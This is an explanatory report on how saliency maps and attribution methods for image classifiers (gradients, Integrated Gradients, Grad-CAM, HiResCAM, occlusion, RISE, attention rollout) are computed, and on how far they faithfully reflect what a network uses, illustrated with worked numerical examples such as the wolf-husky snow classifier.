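# How well saliency maps and feature visualisations show what an image classifier uses to recognise a class

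## Class scores, evidence and what it means to test an explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "wolf", "husky" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled photographs sets these weights. The most widely used training collection, a subset of ImageNet, has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Networks trained on it classify new photographs well, but no programmer wrote down the rule they follow, and there are too many weights for a person to read. A network may recognise a wolf by its muzzle or by the snow that often appears in photographs of wolves.

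Researchers use two kinds of picture to find out what an image classifier uses to recognise a class. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is an array the same shape as the image that scores how important each pixel or region is to one of the network's outputs for that image. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to strongly activate a chosen part of the network, which in this report is usually the output for a class. Neither is guaranteed to reflect what the network computes.

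### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. TU Delft's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a set of course notes, describes the whole network as one differentiable function from those numbers to a score for each class. "Differentiable" means that we can calculate how much a very small change to any pixel would change any score.

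The simplest such function has a single layer. Stanford CS231n (2025), a lecture course on computer vision, works through an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes: cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and one added constant, the bias. The dog's weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0.0 and its bias is 3.2, so its score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0.0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

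The same sum with the other weights gives −96.8 for the cat and 60.75 for the ship (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship's bias of −1.2). The dog has the highest score, and explaining why takes no special method. The second pixel adds 300.3 to the dog's score, 57.75 to the ship's and −115.5 to the cat's, so it is strong evidence for a dog over either alternative. A pattern is evidence for a class when it raises that class's score relative to the others, so a pixel that raised all three scores equally would not be evidence for any of them.

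A deep network cannot be read this easily because it stacks many layers with a non-linear step between them, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. A pixel's contribution therefore depends on the values of the other pixels.

In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters over their input. In an example from Hacettepe University lecture slides, the input is a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, and a filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so it has 75 weights. Multiplying the weights by the pixel values and summing the results at every position gives a 28 × 28 grid of responses. Six filters give six grids, called channels, which together form the input to the next layer. A unit, or neuron, is a single number inside the network, such as one filter's response at one position or the final score for one class. A vision transformer, the main alternative design, first cuts the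 image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its later layers mix information between patches.

Whatever the design, the last layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit. Scores can have any size and sign, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

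where the sum runs over all the classes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) splits the calculation into three steps: exponentiate each score, add up the results, divide each result by the total. Take scores of 2 for wolf, 1 for husky and 0 for cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their total is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 10 to all three scores would change none of these, because only the differences count.

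If the husky's score falls from 1 to −1 while the wolf's stays at 2, the wolf's probability rises to 84.4%. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on synthesising images for the parts of a network, describes a logit as the evidence for its class and a softmax probability as how likely that class is given all the evidence. It adds that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely.

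What a saliency map should show depends on whether it explains a class's score or its probability. Suppose part of a photograph only lowers the husky's score. Hiding it lowers the wolf's probability but doesn't change the wolf's score, so a correct map for the probability marks that part and a correct map for the score leaves it blank. Two maps of the same photograph can therefore differ simply because they explain different numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the pre-softmax score, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) allows either.

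### One image or a whole class

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a specific decision, from global ones, which concern the model's overall decision logic. Attribution maps are local because they divide the credit for one output on one photograph among that photograph's pixels or regions. A feature visualisation of a class unit does not start from a particular photograph, and people read it as a global explanation of what the unit responds to.

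In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn against generalising from an explanation of one prediction to the whole model. A feature that matters to the model overall may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. For example, a classifier might rely on snow to recognise most wolves but not use it for a wolf standing in grass. They propose explaining several representative predictions and forming a view of the model from those. This is sensible, but the reliability of that view depends on how representative the sample is.

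### Faithfulness, plausibility and predictive validity

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to see whether people would notice its flaw. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

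This classifier might label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. One saliency map of that decision might highlight the snow, and another the dog's face.

The snow map is faithful, though it looks wrong to most people because snow is not part of a wolf. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The face map is plausible instead. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what a person would expect or point to. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers usually measure it by comparing a model's highlights with highlights people have drawn, or by asking people directly. The face map would probably score higher on either measure, and anyone relying on it would deploy a faulty classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe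 a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They think it may be the worst outcome of all if the explanation shown with the prediction is convincing but false.

As Fel (2024) points out in *Sparks of Explainability*, even a faithful attribution map shows only "where" in the image the model finds the evidence it uses, not "what" that evidence is. In the husky photograph, the model could be using the texture of the snow, its whiteness, or just brightness near the bottom edge, and the 60 test photographs do not show which.

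Predictive validity is the degree to which an explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. If a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, someone who has studied maps that highlight the snow will correctly expect it to label a wolf on grass "husky". Someone whose maps highlighted the animals' faces will expect the correct label every time, and so will be wrong whenever the classifier is. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measures predictive validity with a test called predicting the predictor. Participants first study images along with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs on new images without seeing explanations. If the explanations were visible in the second phase, and every "wolf" map were red and every "husky" map blue, participants could score perfectly without learning anything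 about snow.

An explanation can be faithful without having predictive validity, or the reverse. As Colin and colleagues point out, a complete list of a classifier's weights is entirely faithful but far too complex for anyone to use. Now suppose a classifier relies on snow, and every snowy photograph in a collection also contains pine trees. A map that wrongly marks the pines will lead to good forecasts on that collection but bad ones on photographs of treeless snowfields. Researchers who claim predictive validity therefore need to state which images the forecasts covered.

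An explanation can help people at their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting errors because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Studies with people are rare in any case. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that 128 (0.7%) included some form of human study.

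Faithfulness has more than one meaning when people try to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's reasoning process. Shanklin and colleagues require it to reflect the model's behaviour on a particular input, which is easier to check because one can change the input and see how the score changes. Two common criteria for this check, both from work on text, are sufficiency (the score should barely fall when only the parts the explanation marks are kept) and comprehensiveness (the score should fall a lot when those parts are removed).

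Suppose a photograph has a bank of snow on each side of the animal, either bank is enough for "wolf", and a map marks only the left one. The probability of "wolf" is 0.95 on the whole picture, 0.93 with only the left bank showing and 0.94 with the left bank hidden. The map does very well on sufficiency, with a fall of 0.02, and very badly on comprehensiveness, with a fall of 0.01. It supports the claim that the left bank is enough for the classifier to answer "wolf", but not the claim that the answer depends on that bank. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, so whoever applies a test has to justify its details by how the explanation will be used. That seems right, and it means that readers learn rather little from being told only that a method "is faithful".

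### The missing answer key

All this matters more because an ordinary trained network has no correct map against which researchers could check a saliency map. Mucsányi and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who already had the true explanation of a network's decision would not need a method for producing one. The network's weights determine every output, but people cannot read an explanation from them.

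People cannot reliably judge a saliency map by eye either, because they see the photograph and the label but not the computation between them. If the map highlights the background, they cannot tell whether the map is wrong or the classifier really uses the background. Approving a map because it matches one's own idea of the right evidence is confirmation bias, which Mucsányi and colleagues find in well-known papers. One common practice scores a map by whether its brightest region overlaps sufficiently with a hand-drawn box around the object. A high score shows that the map finds the object, but if the classifier was using the road under a car, a map with a lower score may be the better explanation.

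The husky classifier looks like an exception because its makers knew it relied on snow. They had chosen the training photographs and then checked its answers on 60 more, which gave them stronger evidence than a map of a single picture would have. LIME works out which regions matter by covering them, and *LIMEtree* (2020) found that LIME's explanation of a husky photograph changed with the colour of the cover. Filling snowy regions with their own average colour leaves an off-white mosaic that still resembles snow, so the snow has not really been removed. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on the importance of the snow in that one famous picture.

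Researchers still need a way to choose between maps, because the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. Researchers can work out a property that a faithful explanation should have and test for it. Most such tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at confirming that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simple enough to read is an approximation, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

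Researchers use a variety of substitutes. They replace a model's weights or training labels with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. They delete the pixels that a map ranks highest, or restore them to a blank image, and track the class score. They plant a cue in the training photographs, such as a printed caption, so that they know roughly what the model must be using. Some prove theorems about how much an explanation of a given form can reveal about a model's behaviour, and others ask people to predict that behaviour. Researchers also compare maps and visualisations with search-based methods, which run the model on many candidate regions or patterns and keep those that best produce the class.

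## How attribution maps are computed

For the one-layer classifier with four pixels, one multiplication gave each pixel's contribution. A deep network has no such product, so an attribution method has to use a substitute. Some methods compute derivatives by working backwards through the layers. Others cover parts of the image and run the network again. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, because its designer must decide, for example, what a missing pixel looks like.

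### The gradient, alone and times the input

The simplest map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel can move the score. A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates the score $S_c$ of class $c$:

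$$S_c(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The list $w$ is the gradient, which holds one derivative for each colour of each pixel. A single backward pass computes all of them. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute values of these derivatives and keep the largest of the three at each pixel, which gives a map the size of the image. Starting from the class's probability instead of its score gives a different gradient.

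A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. In the four-pixel example, the third pixel has the largest gradient for "dog" because it has the largest weight, although the second pixel adds about six times as much to the score. Without signs, the map also cannot show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score.

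Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value corrects the ranking. For a linear classifier, this product, called gradient times input, is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with the value zero never appears in the map. If black is zero and a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the map leaves the ball blank. The multiplication can also copy an edge from the photograph into the map where the gradient has none.

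### Integrated Gradients and the saturation problem

A gradient describes the score only at the image itself, where the score may already have levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, then stays at 1. Compared with a baseline of $x = 0$, an input of $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Since $x$ is the only input, it should get all the credit for this change. But $f$ is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. A classifier that needs a certain amount of snow to answer "wolf" could behave in the same way. In a very snowy photograph, a little more or less snow would not change the output, so the gradient map would be blank over the snow.

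Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients at every point on a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. The credit for pixel value $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the output to explain. In the example, the line runs through the points $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by 2 − 0 gives 1, the full change in the output.

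The credits always add up in this way, a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if the error is too large. The map therefore requires 20 to 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

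Completeness fixes the total credit but not each input's share. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input. An older rule from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. They favour the straight line because no other single path always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove four new results that single out the method. These theorems are useful to someone who already accepts the axioms,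 but they cannot show that the axioms suit a particular question about a classifier.

The user also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black one, though they accept that an image of pure noise would also qualify. The choice matters because the factor $x_i - x'_i$, and therefore the attribution, is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. A black baseline again gives the black ball zero attribution, while a white one allows the ball to receive some but gives the white background none.

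### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs look speckled. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives themselves are unstable. They added noise too faint to see to a photograph. The classifier kept giving the correct answer, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the maps $M_c$ of many noisy copies:

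$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. This averaging also works with other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. This tests whether a map looks plausible, and a faithful map would fail the test if the classifier relied on snow in the background. The averaging also introduces error, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024), because the added noise pushes some pixel values outside the range that a real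 image can have. The paper reports noise from this source in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

### Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, change the backward pass itself. When an ordinary backward pass reaches a ReLU, it lets the derivative $R$ through if the ReLU's input $z$ was positive and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that $R$ must be positive too:

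$$R_{\text{gradient}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0], \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

If $z$ is 3 and $R$ is −2, the ordinary pass sends back −2 and the guided pass sends back 0. The guided pass is meant to leave out units that lower the output under study, and it produces sharp pictures with fine detail such as stripes and ears.

Springenberg and colleagues say that guided backpropagation does not compute a true gradient, so a value in the map can't be read as "how much the score would change". Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the method can give zero credit to an input that changed the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the method's "cat" and "dog" maps are almost the same. Tests with random weights also show that the maps depend little on the network's weights.

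Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, uses another modified backward pass. It starts with the class score as the "relevance" of the output unit. Each unit then hands its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so a unit with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 hands back 4 and 2. Contributions can also be negative. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a common rule for this case, shown here without its terms for biases and numerical stability:

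$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-}\right) R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $[\cdot]^+$ and $[\cdot]^-$ give the sizes of the positive and negative contributions. Setting $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. The user still has to choose $\alpha$, and different choices produce different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues make the more basic objection that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, because its results depend on how the layers are arranged.

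### Grad-CAM and the class activation map

Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late convolutional layer, often 14 × 14 cells, where units respond to object parts rather than edges. Let $A^k$ be the grid of responses in channel $k$, $y^c$ the score of class $c$ and $Z$ the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues first give each channel a weight, the average of the gradient over the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

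They then add up the channels with these weights, set negative cells to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the photograph:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Unlike the guided backpropagation map, it highlighted the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" in the photograph with both animals. Its main practical weakness is its coarse grid. In one example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map missed the thin frames of bicycles. They tried to recover detail by multiplying it by the guided backpropagation map, but that detail comes from a method with the faults described above.

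Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, or CAM, by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM requires a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the whole grid and computes the class scores from those averages with one linear layer. Many popular networks, including the ResNet family, end this way, and for them we can work out exactly what the map means. With $w_k^c$ as the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ as the bias, the score is

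$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right)$$

Both sums are finite, so we can swap their order:

$$S_c - b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, and its average over the grid is the class score without the bias. (Zhou and colleagues sum the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.) In such a network, the derivative of the score with respect to any cell of channel $k$ is $w_k^c/Z$. Grad-CAM's channel weight is therefore also $w_k^c/Z$. Before clipping, its map is $M_c/Z$, which looks identical to $M_c$ once both are rescaled for display.

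If a ReLU clips a map's negative values to zero, the map's average plus the bias no longer equals the class score. Suppose a map has four cells with the values 6, 2, −3 and −1. They average 1, so the score is 1 plus the bias. After the ReLU, the values are 6, 2, 0 and 0, which average 2, and a reader can no longer see that half the picture counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues clip the map because it helps to locate objects. Without the ReLU, their localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a better reason to clip maps meant to locate objects than maps meant to explain the score.

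The identity also applies to cells of the last layer, not to pixels. Each cell responds to a region of the photograph that is often much larger than the square it covers in the enlarged map, so a bright square over the husky's head may be partly due to the snow beside it.

### HiResCAM's objection to averaging

Many networks do not average over the grid before the final layer, so a channel can raise the class score in one place and lower it in another. Draelos and Carin (2020) object in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM's averaging removes this difference. For example, if a channel has two cells with responses of 3 and 1 and final-layer weights of −1 and 5, the first cell contributes −3 to the score and the second contributes 5. Grad-CAM multiplies both responses by the average weight, 2, and produces a map of 6 and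 2, so it most strongly highlights the cell that lowered the score.

HiResCAM multiplies each response by its own gradient before it adds up the channels:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example this gives −3 and 5, the actual contributions. The same holds whenever a single linear layer follows the last convolutional layer, because the gradient is then that layer's weights, and the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the score.

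Draelos and Carin's guarantee for HiResCAM does not cover networks that end in several fully connected layers, as the older VGG networks do. In networks that end in average pooling, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step to show the difference between the methods. On these variants, the distance between Grad-CAM's map and "the locations the model used" ranged from about 0.6 to 3.0 depending on the class. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because its own map defined those locations, so the result adds no evidence beyond the proof.

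In their study, 42 online workers compared 250 pairs of maps. Although Grad-CAM's maps showed the calculation inaccurately, the workers judged their highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped hand-drawn outlines of the objects slightly better.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) restates the objection that averaging the gradient assumes a channel matters equally everywhere, which is doubtful when the evidence is a small tumour in a brain scan. Its method instead keeps the strongest spatial patterns in the gradient and combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans, it placed its brightest point on the tumour 71% more often than HiResCAM, the best of the eight existing methods tested. The margin was smaller for larger objects in ordinary photographs.

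### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for these classifiers: cover one part of the image, run the classifier, move the cover and repeat. The value for a region $r$ is the fall in the class score,

$$O_c(r) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } r \text{ covered})$$

and a negative value means that covering the region helped the class. Selvaraju and colleagues tried covers from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and found 35 × 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Each position of the cover takes another run of the network, which makes occlusion far slower than Grad-CAM.

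An occlusion map shows how much the score changes when a square of a chosen colour covers each part of the image. A small change does not mean that the covered content is unimportant. In the earlier photograph with two banks of snow, either bank was enough for "wolf", and hiding the left one lowered the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94. Suppose that hiding the right one lowers it to 0.93 and hiding both lowers it to 0.10. If the square can cover only one bank at a time, the map gives them values of 0.01 and 0.02, so it is nearly blank over the only evidence the classifier uses.

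RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoids this by covering many places at once. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and gives pixel $\lambda$ the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues fill a small grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would need far more samples, and such tiny changes can affect a classifier's output unpredictably.

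With the two banks of snow, the class score is 0.95 when both are shown, 0.94 when only the right is shown, 0.93 when only the left is shown and 0.10 when both are hidden. If all four combinations are equally likely, the left bank gets (0.95 + 0.93)/2 = 0.94 and the right bank gets (0.95 + 0.94)/2 = 0.945. A patch of sky that doesn't affect the score gets the average of all four, 0.73. RISE therefore marks both banks, but the sky's value is far from zero, so only differences within a map are informative. The values also depend on how often the masks hide both banks together.

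In one example from the RISE paper, a network gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Like RISE, LIME covers random combinations of regions, but it fixes the regions in advance and fits a linear model to the results. Both methods need many runs of the network on pictures unlike any photograph. Both also choose what to cover at random, whereas later methods search for regions that are enough for the network to recognise a class.

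### Attention rollout for transformers

A vision transformer has attention weights instead of a convolutional grid. In each layer, every image patch receives information from the others, and its attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much comes from each. An extra "class token" receives information the same way, and the classifier computes its scores from this token after the last layer.

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the attention weights through all the layers. A layer also carries each token's old content forward unchanged, so the usual version, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets it out, mixes the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$:

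$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{Rollout} = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

$\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over the layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The map is the class token's row of the product, laid out as an image.

Suppose a model has two layers and two patches, snow and dog, and each patch attends only to itself. In both layers the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.6 to the snow and 0.2 to the dog. Averaging these weights with the identity matrix changes them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After two layers the snow's share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.48 and the dog's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.16, so the map shows the snow three times as strongly as the dog.

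That map would be the same for "wolf", "husky" and "cat", because the calculation uses no class scores. Rollout shows where the class token's information came from, but some of that information may count against the predicted class or not affect the scores. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that rollout assumes tokens mix linearly in proportion to attention. Real layers also transform what they pass on, so rollout is not an exact record of the network's internal states, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes clear.

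Gradient-weighted rollout brings the class back in. One common form multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to it, drops negative products and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)}_c = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_h^{(l)}}\odot A_h^{(l)}\right)$$

The method then multiplies the layers together as before. If the class token attends to the snow but the "husky" score doesn't change with that attention, the snow doesn't appear in the "husky" map. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight whole heads differently instead of averaging them equally. Both methods depend on local derivatives, so a score that has levelled off can cause the same problem as in the saturation example.

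LRP needs changes for transformers too, because the attention weights and normalisation steps depend on the input and relevance no longer adds up from layer to layer. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the usual repair, which is to treat both as fixed numbers taken from the forward pass.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) tests a new method on a VGG network and compares it with guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion and two methods related to Grad-CAM. These are Grad-CAM++, which refines Grad-CAM's averaging, and LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately so that earlier, finer layers can be used. The paper's main table omits the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, though most of the methods in it use gradients. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of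 explanations for object detectors, still presents RISE as an option for any vision model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applies rollout to a vision transformer.

Pointing to the object is weak evidence that an attribution map is faithful to the network. Zimmermann and Loho found that the brightest point of a guided backpropagation map fell on the object about 88% of the time, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients and 72% for occlusion. Guided backpropagation does well on this measure because its maps trace objects, which they can do even when they reveal little about how the network tells one class from another.

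## Whether a map shows evidence for one class rather than another

A map that highlights the animal in a photograph of a husky doesn't show why the network answered "husky" rather than "wolf". The fur may raise the husky and wolf scores equally, in which case it is important for the husky score but isn't evidence for a husky over a wolf. Any method that explains one score at a time can miss this difference.

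Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, checked whether maps change with the class. They took the two classes that a network ranked highest for a photograph, made a map for each, and measured what fraction of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half. Most of the five Grad-CAM-style methods they tried failed, across four convolutional networks and two datasets. The maps could still be correct, because a network could use different features of the same muzzle for "wolf" and "husky", and both maps would highlight only the muzzle. But identical maps don't show why the network ranked one class above the other.

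### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give a more basic reason to distrust maps of a single class score. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to the score of every class:

$$\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x) \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Every exponential in the softmax formula gains the same factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

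$$\tilde p_c = \frac{e^{z_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{z_c}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_c$$

The new network gives the same probabilities as the old one on every image. But its score gradients are $\nabla z_k + \nabla g$, so whoever picks $g$ can make almost any pattern appear in every class's map.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a standard VGG19 network. Their $g$ was ten times the summed activity in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer. For a photograph with a soccer ball, the Grad-CAM maps for the "soccer ball" and "maze" scores both moved to the top-left corner of the picture. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. More training would not remove the fault, because $g$ has no effect on the training loss. Occlusion maps of the score are also affected, even though they don't use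 gradients, because covering part of the image changes $g$.

The altered maps accurately show that the altered scores depend on the corner, but they don't explain the classification. This problem could arise without tampering, because training constrains only the differences between scores, not the part common to all of them. Lerma and Lucas think this is conceivable, but their experiment shows only that someone can cause the problem deliberately.

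Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that score gradients in ordinary networks look sensible because a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like. If we read $e^{z_k(x)}$ as proportional to the joint probability of image $x$ and class $k$, Bayes' rule gives back the softmax formula, and the score gradient points towards more typical images of the class. They tested this on small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset by adding a training term that improved this image model. The gradients became better at picking out pixels whose removal did little harm to accuracy, while a term that worsened the image model made them worse at this. On this reading, a "wolf" map may partly show what is typical of wolf photographs, including features just as typical of husky photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients to explain classifications.

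### The gradient of a probability is a contrast

The probability does not have this freedom, and its gradient shows why. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying by $p_c$, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, we get

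$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

Each term compares class $c$ with one alternative and weights the comparison by that alternative's probability. Anything added equally to every class score cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

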